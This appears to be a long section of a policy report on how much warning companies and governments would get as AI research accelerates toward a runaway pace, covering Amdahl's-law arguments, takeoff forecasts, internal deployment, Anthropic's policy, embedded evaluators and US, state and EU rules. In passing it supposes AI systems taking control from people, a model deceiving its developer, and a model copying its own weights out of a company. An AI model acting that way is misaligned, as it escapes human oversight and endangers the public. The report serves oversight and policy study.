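It is hard to say whether the acceleration extended beyond Anthropic, because the other companies measured different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September, reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. That ratio measures effort, not progress, and without a comparison of the pace before and after, it can't be used to confirm or contradict METR's 2x.

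Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

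The remaining 12% of changes is less than half of Anthropic's 26%, which would fit with a smaller effect on the pace. But the 12% is a share of code changes and the 26% is a share of research and development work, and the companies may also distinguish steering from high-level supervision differently.

But a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

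Both statements could be true. AI may have done a growing share of the work while something else, such as harder problems or slower growth in another input, held the overall pace steady. Anthropic's policy excludes this situation from its threshold. The newest models may also have changed the pace after the October data, or an executive describing new products may have been less precise than the index. An updated index that includes the November models would help distinguish these explanations.

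## Arguments that the useful window is weeks or months, and the replies

In the central case, 7.6 months pass between 2x and 10x. Some researchers expect much less usable warning. Some of their arguments imply that the acceleration would be so quick that even a company's own staff would have only weeks. Their other arguments imply only that outsiders would find out late.

### Automation may barely change the pace until the end

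Suppose AI does a share f of research work in negligible time and people do the rest at their usual speed. If every project needs all of its parts in fixed proportions, research runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If f also rises without stalling, most of the speed-up arrives in the last few months before full automation.

The formula is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence. People usually cite it as a reason to expect modest gains. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science and finds that doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 65% faster. Todd reasons in the same way that models able to automate less than half of a researcher's work should make the researcher less than twice as productive. But the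 same formula implies a short warning, which is easier to see in another form:

1/(1 − f) = 1 + f/(1 − f)

The increase in speed, as a multiple of the old speed, equals the ratio of automated work to remaining work. At Anthropic, the ratio of work that AI completed with only high-level supervision to all other work roughly doubled each month between March and August 2026. The table shows the formula's results if automation starts at 1% and the ratio of automated to remaining work doubles every month.

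| AI's share of the work | Speed-up in research labour | Months since the share was 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01x | 0 |
| 10% | 1.1x | 3.5 |
| 26% | 1.4x | 5.1 |
| 50% | 2x | 6.6 |
| 80% | 5x | 8.6 |
| 90% | 10x | 9.8 |

An alarm at 2x would leave 3.2 months before 10x, and an alarm at 5x would leave about five weeks.

These are speed-ups in labour, and AI progress would speed up less because it also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the pace of progress rises roughly with labour to the power 0.55. Doubling the pace would then take a 3.5x speed-up in labour, which the formula gives at 72% automation. Increasing it tenfold would take a 66x speed-up, or 98.5% automation. With monthly doubling, going from the doubled pace to the tenfold pace takes 4.7 months. That is somewhat longer than before, but all of it comes after AI has taken over nearly three quarters of the work.

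One reply is that the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on the software engineer Fred Brooks's distinction between accidental complexity, such as awkward tools, and the essential complexity of the problem itself. AI removes the first kind and leaves the second, so the novel part of a project limits the speedup in the same way as the part that has to run in sequence. If people still had to do 15% of AI research for this reason, the formula would cap the speedup at 6.7x, so the pace would never reach 10x.

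*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a related assumption into a growth model. Better AI raises both the output from each automated task and the share of tasks AI can do, but that share never reaches 100%. The share would still pass 90%, so research could reach a runaway pace without ever being fully automatic. Slower automation near the end would add more warning than this limit does. If the ratio of AI work to human work doubled every three months once AI did half the work, going from 2x to 10x in research labour would take nine and a half months.

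The assumption of fixed proportions is also doubtful. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR considered Anthropic's report that its engineers were adding eight times as much code as before. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the rest of the work and finish twice as many projects. With fixed proportions, those projects would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that extra code can partly replace other work, or that people are writing code they would not have bothered to write before.

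In Kwa's simplest model, code can partly replace other work, and research output is proportional to the square root of the product of the two. Eight times the code then gives √8 = 2.8 times the output, more than the 2x limit under Amdahl's law when AI takes over half the work. The estimate barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. With a worse substitute, only an enormous coding speed-up could explain the eightfold rise, and that would free a lot of time for other work, while a smaller speed-up is enough with a better substitute because researchers spend more of the day coding.

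The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the extra code. In METR's early trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code were 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold and the speed-up would be 2.1x. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, thought wordiness and low-value code together might leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would mean a speed-up of 1.6x. Kwa settled on a speed-up of about 2.5x, but others at METR disagree.

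If Kwa is roughly right, speed-ups arrive earlier than Amdahl's law implies, and more of the acceleration is visible before the last tasks are automated. Even if Amdahl's law holds exactly, the share of work that is automated can serve as a leading indicator. In the table, that share takes as long to rise from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%, so someone who acted at 10% would have twice as much warning before 90% as someone who waited for a 2x speed-up, which comes at 50%.

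### A huge workforce could arrive at once

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running one copy, so the chips that trained the model can run a great many copies. If each copy can do a researcher's whole job, and more researchers mean faster progress, then progress should speed up sharply as soon as AI can do the last task that job requires.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made this argument in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 a leading company could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, up from the few hundred it employed in 2024, and that they would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His estimate already allowed for a great deal of waste, since it had a million times more research effort speeding up progress only tenfold. Forethought made the argument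 more cautiously in 2025. It said the chips that trained a leading model could run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. It guessed that the pace of progress would jump to between 3x and 6x. In the central case, a jump to 3x would leave only 4.4 months before 10x, and a jump to 6x would leave 1.3 months.

Aschenbrenner thought that limited compute for experiments was the most important objection. The reply was that automated researchers would waste less of it. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that researchers could use 3 to 10 times less compute on most projects just by avoiding silly bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the informative ones. Those savings would provide most of a tenfold speed-up, but a company could make them only once.

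Aschenbrenner also reported an objection from a friend, James Bradbury. If extra research effort is so valuable, why do the tens of thousands of machine learning researchers in academia contribute so little to progress at the leading companies? One possible answer is that academics lack the companies' chips and unpublished methods. Automated researchers would have the methods, but they would have to share the chips, so this answer doesn't fully resolve the objection.

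Economists often go further. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described an extreme version of their view, in which no amount of extra research labour could make progress more than two or three times as fast. People might also want to approve decisions about safety or law, and waiting for their approval would delay everything. If such a cap held, a 2x alarm could go off correctly without runaway progress ever following. Davidson didn't think anyone knew whether it would hold, because few if any fields had suddenly received a huge amount of labour while their other inputs stayed the same.

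Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why the usual equations may exaggerate what a huge workforce can do. In those equations, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and most of those steps can't start until the one before is finished.

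AI research has similar limits. Some computations in an experiment need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment shorter. A million researchers also need ways to avoid duplicating work and to share and combine results. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology", and Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an example. The useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort these tools can coordinate.

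The pace of progress then depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the usual equations hold. If they improve more slowly, progress may accelerate more gradually or settle into steady exponential growth. A rough calculation suggests the window could be sensitive to this. In the central case, each 1% gain in software efficiency adds 1% to useful research labour. If the tools limited that to 0.8%, the acceleration exponent would fall from 0.39 to 0.8 × 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.11, and going from 2x to 10x would take about two years.

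Trammell's argument is weaker against the initial jump in pace. Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could greatly raise the number of researchers who can work together usefully, because AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. The pace might therefore jump once and then rise slowly. If it jumped to 6x and the exponent was 0.11, about four months would remain before 10x, compared with 1.3 months in the central case. Four months is still less than most governments would need.

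Trammell's limit applies only to the number of automated researchers, and they might become smarter too. He also points out that, for now, copies of one model tend to share the same biases, which could slow progress. A hundred Einsteins, for example, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Researchers could test much of this before full automation. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents stop helping, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools, would be evidence about how big the jump could be.

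### The strongest systems work out of sight

A company usually uses a new model in its own research before it sells access to anyone. During that period, outsiders have no customer complaints, independent tests, press coverage or competitors' reactions to learn from. Their warning therefore begins only when the company decides to tell them something, and by then most of the window may have passed.

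*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows how this could defeat rules meant to catch the problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use, but they rely on undefined terms such as "extensively". A bill in the US Congress would let regulators demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first need enough information to know which company to investigate.

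It is also hard to decide when to test an internal system. Someone can test a product when it is released, but an internal system may change continuously as the company retrains it or connects it to other systems, leaving no obvious day for a new assessment. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring independent tests before internal use, or placing auditors inside some companies. Kwon and Casper point out that the US already has inspectors on site at nuclear plants.

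The reply is that acceleration was partly visible in 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and reported that the pace had doubled. By the spring, Todd could also cite public indices. Epoch AI had found a faster trend since early 2024, and on Anthropic's own index, Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months.

Neither index showed what had caused the change. When outside analysts converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's scale, the model was on the existing trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the high score on Anthropic's index were chance or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost customers about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. A company can't increase model size that much every few months.

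The price of renting chips may be a harder sign to hide. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. Todd reports that rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour and could run about ten GPT-5-level workers, so the price had plenty of room to rise. But customer demand for coding tools could also have caused the increase, and a company that owns its chips can move them from serving customers to research without renting any.

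METR needed Anthropic's permission to do its work, and public indices include internal models only when companies disclose their scores. The reply therefore holds for a company that cooperates but is much weaker for one that wants to keep its progress secret. The window would be just as long at a secretive company, and the company's own managers could use all of it if they measured what was happening.

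### Forecasts put superintelligence a year after automated coding

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, includes a forecast of how quickly AI would improve after automating coding. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but 30 times as fast and in many copies. They assume it arrives in March 2027 and estimate when three further milestones would follow if training compute stopped growing.

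| Milestone | Median date | 80% range | Software progress compared with people working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | none | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25x |
| AI researcher vastly better than any person | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250x |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000x |

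For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need without AI's help, then divide by how much AI speeds up the work. They think people would probably take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. AI's speed-up rises from 5x to 25x along the way, so if it averages about 11x, the work would take a little over four months. They also allow a 15% chance that the coder could already do the researcher's job.

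The later steps are much more speculative. The last one would take people an estimated 95 years, with a range from 2.4 years to a million. Dividing such estimates by equally uncertain speed-ups gives a median of five months, but that figure is too uncertain to treat as a measurement. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note that their forecast relied substantially on intuition.

These short intervals also start late. Software progress is already at 5x when the superhuman coder arrives, so most of the time between a 2x alarm and a runaway pace has passed by then. If the speed-up grows at a steady rate over the next four months, it passes 10x after 1.7 months. The central case uses a different method and gives 1.9 months between 5x and 10x. So someone could accept every date in the table and still think a 2x alarm would leave considerably more time than the table suggests.

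The same forecasters, now working as the AI Futures Project, have since revised their dates several times. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model did, in large part because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A smaller speedup also means fewer early signs. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

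The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update lowered the estimated probability of a very rapid climb to superintelligence by including the time needed to retrain a model before using a new algorithm, which the project had previously left out. Brendan Halstead also assumed a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the climb from an automated coder to AI at the level of top experts take at least six months. To allow for automation of chip research, which the model leaves out, he gave equal chances to this climb having a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum.

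The *AI 2027* forecasters estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed they predicted. If the later steps also ran at 75% speed, the predicted 13 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become about 17.

In the August update, Kokotajlo also guessed that AI was making software engineers about twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one, which is the same quantity as the ratio in Amdahl's law) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speed-up. At that rate, going from 2x to 10x would take 3.2 doublings of the gain, or 16 months, and reaching 20x would take 21 months. Anthropic's staff surveys, taken at face value, imply a doubling time of only two months, which would cut the 16 months to about six. These figures are for coding alone, so AI research as a whole would speed up later and by less.

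It is unclear how far any of these dates can be trusted. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised an earlier version of the model because changing one parameter, which describes how quickly longer tasks become easier for AI, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The switch to software engineers' speed-up was partly a response to this weakness.

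Even a very fast scenario contains some early signs. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to come true. In the resulting timeline, AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast in October 2025, almost 3 times as fast in June 2026 and 5 times as fast in September. It then automates research engineering in December and becomes more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields by March 2027. Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance. Even this timeline has 11 months between the 1.3x and 5x engineering speed-ups.

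It is less clear whether anyone could have recognised the early part. This timeline, which Greenblatt had considered very unlikely, put engineers' speed-up at around 2x in April 2026. That month, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4x, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6x for research labour. The world was ahead of the timeline by the staff's estimate and behind it by Greenblatt's.

### The case for years of visible acceleration

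The best-known argument for a gradual acceleration comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. Many companies will be trying to profit from it, so it will already have had large effects by the time the better one arrives. If usefulness improves continuously and people use each system when it becomes useful, the most extreme change should come after years of obvious change.

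Christiano proposed counting a takeoff as gradual if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years still requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. Christiano stressed that AI changes the world sooner in a gradual takeoff, because the weaker systems matter too.

The usual counterexample is human evolution. Only humans build cities, although their brains differ fairly little from those of chimpanzees. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so their lack of it is weak evidence of how abruptly a system improves when someone deliberately works on that ability. AI companies work on useful abilities at every stage, and they pay people to find and fix whatever limits their models.

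The record of 2026 fits much of this argument. AI's share of research rose gradually over months, and the pace at Anthropic roughly doubled while people still did much of the work. Todd adds another reason to expect a long approach to takeoff. If AI made research labour 1.6 times as productive in the spring, overall progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast, and in the default version of the AI Futures Model, takeoff comes about two years after that point.

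Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow work of changing how organisations operate. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. In medicine, law or government, mistakes can do serious harm and rules are strict, so a far better model might change little for years. On this view, society would have a long time to respond even if AI research sped up sharply.

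This argument is strong for hospitals but much weaker for AI companies, which own the models, employ the people who understand them best, and can change their own procedures in a week. Some friction remains, since people still have to review code and approve large training runs. But slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop a company's research from reaching 10x. It could even make the acceleration harder to notice, because people who judged AI by its effect on their own workplace would see little change.

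Continuous progress doesn't guarantee a long window either. The central case has no jumps, yet the pace goes from 2x to 10x in 7.6 months. Christiano's argument makes it likely that visible signs will come before runaway progress, but how long before depends on the strength of the feedback.

The economic warning in Christiano's test could also come too late. Suppose AI systems took control from people in late 2029, without any sudden jump in the pace of research. A four-year doubling of world output could finish before then only if it had begun by late 2025. Output was growing at about 3% a year at that point, so growth over the remaining three years would have to average about 25% a year. If growth were slower, the takeover would come before the doubling was complete, and people would have to rely on signs from inside the AI companies.

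### Which arguments shorten the acceleration itself

The workforce jump is the most serious of these arguments because it would shorten the warning for everyone. In the central case, even a company that measured its pace perfectly every day would have 1.3 months between a jump to 6x and reaching 10x. If outsiders learned of the jump 113 days late, as they did with Anthropic's July models, they would hear about it roughly two and a half months after the company reached 10x.

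Without a jump, the same 113 days use up about half of the 7.6 months, and the company could restore most of that time by publishing sooner. Secrecy is therefore easier to fix than a jump. Openness after a jump would not restore the lost months, so the warning would have to come before full automation.

Amdahl's law matters in that period because it implies that the pace can climb very steeply near the end, which shortens the time left after a 2x alarm. But AI's share of the work rises before the pace does, and a company can track that share from its own records. The law is therefore a good reason not to wait for a change in pace, but it does not show that warning is impossible.

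The scenario forecasts give precise dates, but they rest on the same arguments about a large workforce and about better AI speeding up research, so they aren't separate evidence for someone who already accepts those arguments. They do help show how long each step might take. If Kokotajlo's August guesses are right, the speedup for software engineers will grow from 2x to 10x over about 16 months, and much of that growth will come before research as a whole has sped up nearly as much.

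## How quickly AI developers and governments have responded

A few months of warning is enough only if a company or government can act in that time. Nobody has had to stop a runaway acceleration, so there is no direct record of how long that would take. But developers and governments took several steps on frontier AI (the most capable models) in 2025 and 2026, and the dates give a rough idea of how quickly they act.

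| Trigger | Action | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on access to new models, early June 2026 | Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models, 12 June | At most 11 days |
| That withdrawal | Anthropic restores the models, 1 July | 19 days |
| Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown, 12 September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord, 29 September | 17 days |
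| Employees' letter asks for ways to pace AI development, 28 July 2026 | The same accord | 63 days |
| Anthropic declares its acceleration threshold met, 10 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a training delay and a waiting period, 30 November | 20 days |
| Anthropic promises to let evaluators work inside the company, 12 September 2026 | METR staff receive access, announced 15 October | 33 days |
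| OpenAI signs the White House accord, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors, mid-November | About 7 weeks |
| California senator introduces SB 53, January 2025 | Governor signs it in September 2025; in force January 2026 | 9 months to signing, 12 to effect |
| New York legislator introduces the RAISE Act, March 2025 | Governor signs it in December 2025; in force January 2027 | 9 months to signing, 22 to effect |
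| Illinois governor signs SB 315, July 2026 | In force January 2027; first audits 2028 | 5 months to effect, at least 17 to audits |
| European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 51 months |

Some rows show only that one event followed another. Anthropic gave other reasons for its November measures, for example, and the White House may have been planning its accord before anyone called for a slowdown.

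Even so, response times differed widely. The US government used an existing power within days, companies changed their own practices in three to seven weeks, and new laws took a year or more. California's law was the quickest at twelve months, which is longer than the 7.6 months between 2x and 10x in the central case.

### What Anthropic's policy requires past the threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It replaced that pledge with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

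Under the July 2026 version of the policy, crossing the acceleration threshold mainly calls for more safety work and more scrutiny. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version.

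Anthropic also lists what it thinks all developers should do at this point, including maintaining security good enough to stop most attacks by leading state hackers and making a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals. It doesn't promise to meet these standards regardless of what others do. It does promise to delay development if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.

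That condition will seldom hold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The rule on outside review applies to models that Anthropic judges to be past the threshold, but its declaration of 10 November was about future models. Read literally, the declaration may not have required anything new immediately.

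Even if the rule applied at once, the review could take months. On Anthropic's usual schedule, the next risk report could appear as late as February 2027, and the reviewer's 30 days would end in March, four months after the declaration. In the central case, the pace would rise from 2x to about 3.5x in those four months. A quicker rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. But those 30 days also start only once the company has reached a conclusion about an existing model.

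Anthropic can change these rules quickly too. It published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February and had revised it four times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. Quick revisions help when a definition is unclear, as with the wording about doubling. But the policy is weak evidence of what the company would do under pressure, because the board could approve a different one within weeks.

### What Anthropic did after 10 November

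On 30 November, 20 days after the declaration, Anthropic announced that it was slowing part of its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the measures as first steps towards a law he would like to see. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

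Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work from teams that make models more capable, after moving dozens in recent months (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Outsiders can't tell whether it has also moved chips, because it had dropped METR's check of how it divides its compute.

Amodei described the delay as a precaution to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and improve alignment (how reliably its models act as intended). He did not link the delay to the threshold, but Anthropic's policy recommends both measures once the threshold is passed, so the declaration may have influenced the decision. However, pretraining was due to start in November, and the company may well have decided to postpone it before the 10th. If so, the 20 days measure only how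 long the public waited to hear about the response.

The one-time delay postpones the next model, and the help that model would give to research, by six weeks or a little more. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

A waiting period applies to each new frontier model. If one round of improvement takes three months, a 14-day wait makes the round about 15% longer. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would make it 67% to 100% longer. Progress would slow by less than this, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

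Fourteen days is also very little time to examine a new model, because METR's standard tests of task length typically take at least one to two weeks. That leaves almost no time to investigate worrying results.

Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This may be the most relevant precedent, since a new model speeds up research only once researchers can use it.

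Anthropic's competitors did not visibly slow down, and Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google kept updating their models frequently. A delay at one company adds to the warning window only if that company would otherwise have reached a runaway pace first. If a competitor was just behind, a six-week delay at Anthropic might add almost nothing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive it. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

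Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. How narrow they will be in practice is uncertain. METR did most of the work for its November assessment before this access began, so the heavy redactions in that assessment came under broader redaction terms.

Permanent access should at least save time. In the summer, 28 days passed between the date of the July models and the start of METR's work. Evaluators already on site could begin at once and repeat the same measurements every month. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially important for detecting acceleration, because measuring a change of pace requires taking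 the same measurement more than once.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges doubts that any of this restrains Anthropic, and argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

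Anthropic sets a similar standard for the outside reviewers of its risk reports, who may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. METR gave some reassurance about its independence in November, when it published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. The objection about the evaluators' authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, whom a bank can't send away, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to work there.

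OpenAI's arrangement is similar but divides the work among four organisations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay to protect trade secrets could add weeks to the reporting lag. But METR now works at both companies, so it might be able to compare their pace using the same method, which outsiders haven't been able to do.

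### The federal government in June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. By 10 June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei was asking the government to go further and require tests for dangers that included automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei thought governments were far too slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

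Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

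The department acted within 11 days of the order, without needing a new law, and its action covered a leading company's strongest products. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that governments can't keep up with AI. The first worked example allowed nine months for a response, which looks far too pessimistic for this kind of action.

But those 11 days don't include the time officials had already spent deciding what worried them. The action also concerned models that Anthropic was offering to customers, and withdrawing a model from sale doesn't by itself stop a company from using it in research, where the acceleration would happen. Giving the government access before release has the same weakness. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, 30 days' notice reaches the government two months after that use began. If the company never releases the model, the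 government may get no notice.

The same events would alarm anyone worried about arbitrary power. The government had called its framework voluntary, but within days it was compelling one company to withdraw its products. US export-control law exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

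Officials could apparently act quickly because they needed so little agreement from anyone else, but that also seems to make their power easy to abuse. Abuse could shorten future warnings, because a company that expects to lose its products if it admits to an acceleration has a reason to measure less often or report later. Companies would have less reason for that fear if officials published their criteria, and writing the criteria beforehand would keep them from delaying an order.

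The next federal step put much less pressure on companies. On 29 September the White House published an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The commitments are voluntary and include working with independent auditors or evaluators. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that an executive order came out the same day and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

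The accord came only 17 days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but it did not slow AI development. Governments and companies can agree quickly when an agreement requires little of them, so 17 days is a poor estimate of how long a binding limit would take.

### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53 took effect about twelve months after it was introduced. The same senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Counting from that bill, California took almost two years to put a law in force.

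New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. The governor took another six months to sign it, and it takes effect more than twelve months after that. Over half of the 22 months between introduction and effect therefore come after the political argument was settled. Companies need some of that time to prepare, but a legislature that expected a short warning window could set an earlier effective date.

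SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

None of these deadlines starts when research speeds up. In California, a critical safety incident means something like a death or injury after a company loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A company's research speedup could grow from 2x to 10x without any incident to report.

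SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is the law's closest equivalent to a report on acceleration, which a company could mention there, but companies don't have to report the pace of progress or AI's share of the research. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

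If a state added acceleration to its list of incidents, developers working at 2x speed could make what used to be a month of progress within California's 15-day deadline, which is tolerable. At 10x, they could make five months of progress in those 15 days, and one month within New York's 72 hours. The larger delay would probably come before the deadline began, because someone would first have to establish that research had sped up. METR's investigation alone took 78 days at Anthropic.

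Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor might notice an acceleration that a company had not reported. But the first audits come in 2028, and at a runaway pace, the year between audits would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

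The European Union's rules come closer to covering acceleration. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act for the models that pose the greatest risks. It lists loss of control as a risk they must always assess, and the ability to automate AI research as a capability to consider. Developers who sign the code must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. That estimate could serve as a leading indicator because developers have to make it before they have the model.

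The code requires developers to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They have 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. As in the American laws, faster research does not count as an incident. Each developer also defines its own risk tiers, so two companies whose research is moving at the same pace could give very different estimates, or none that mention research.

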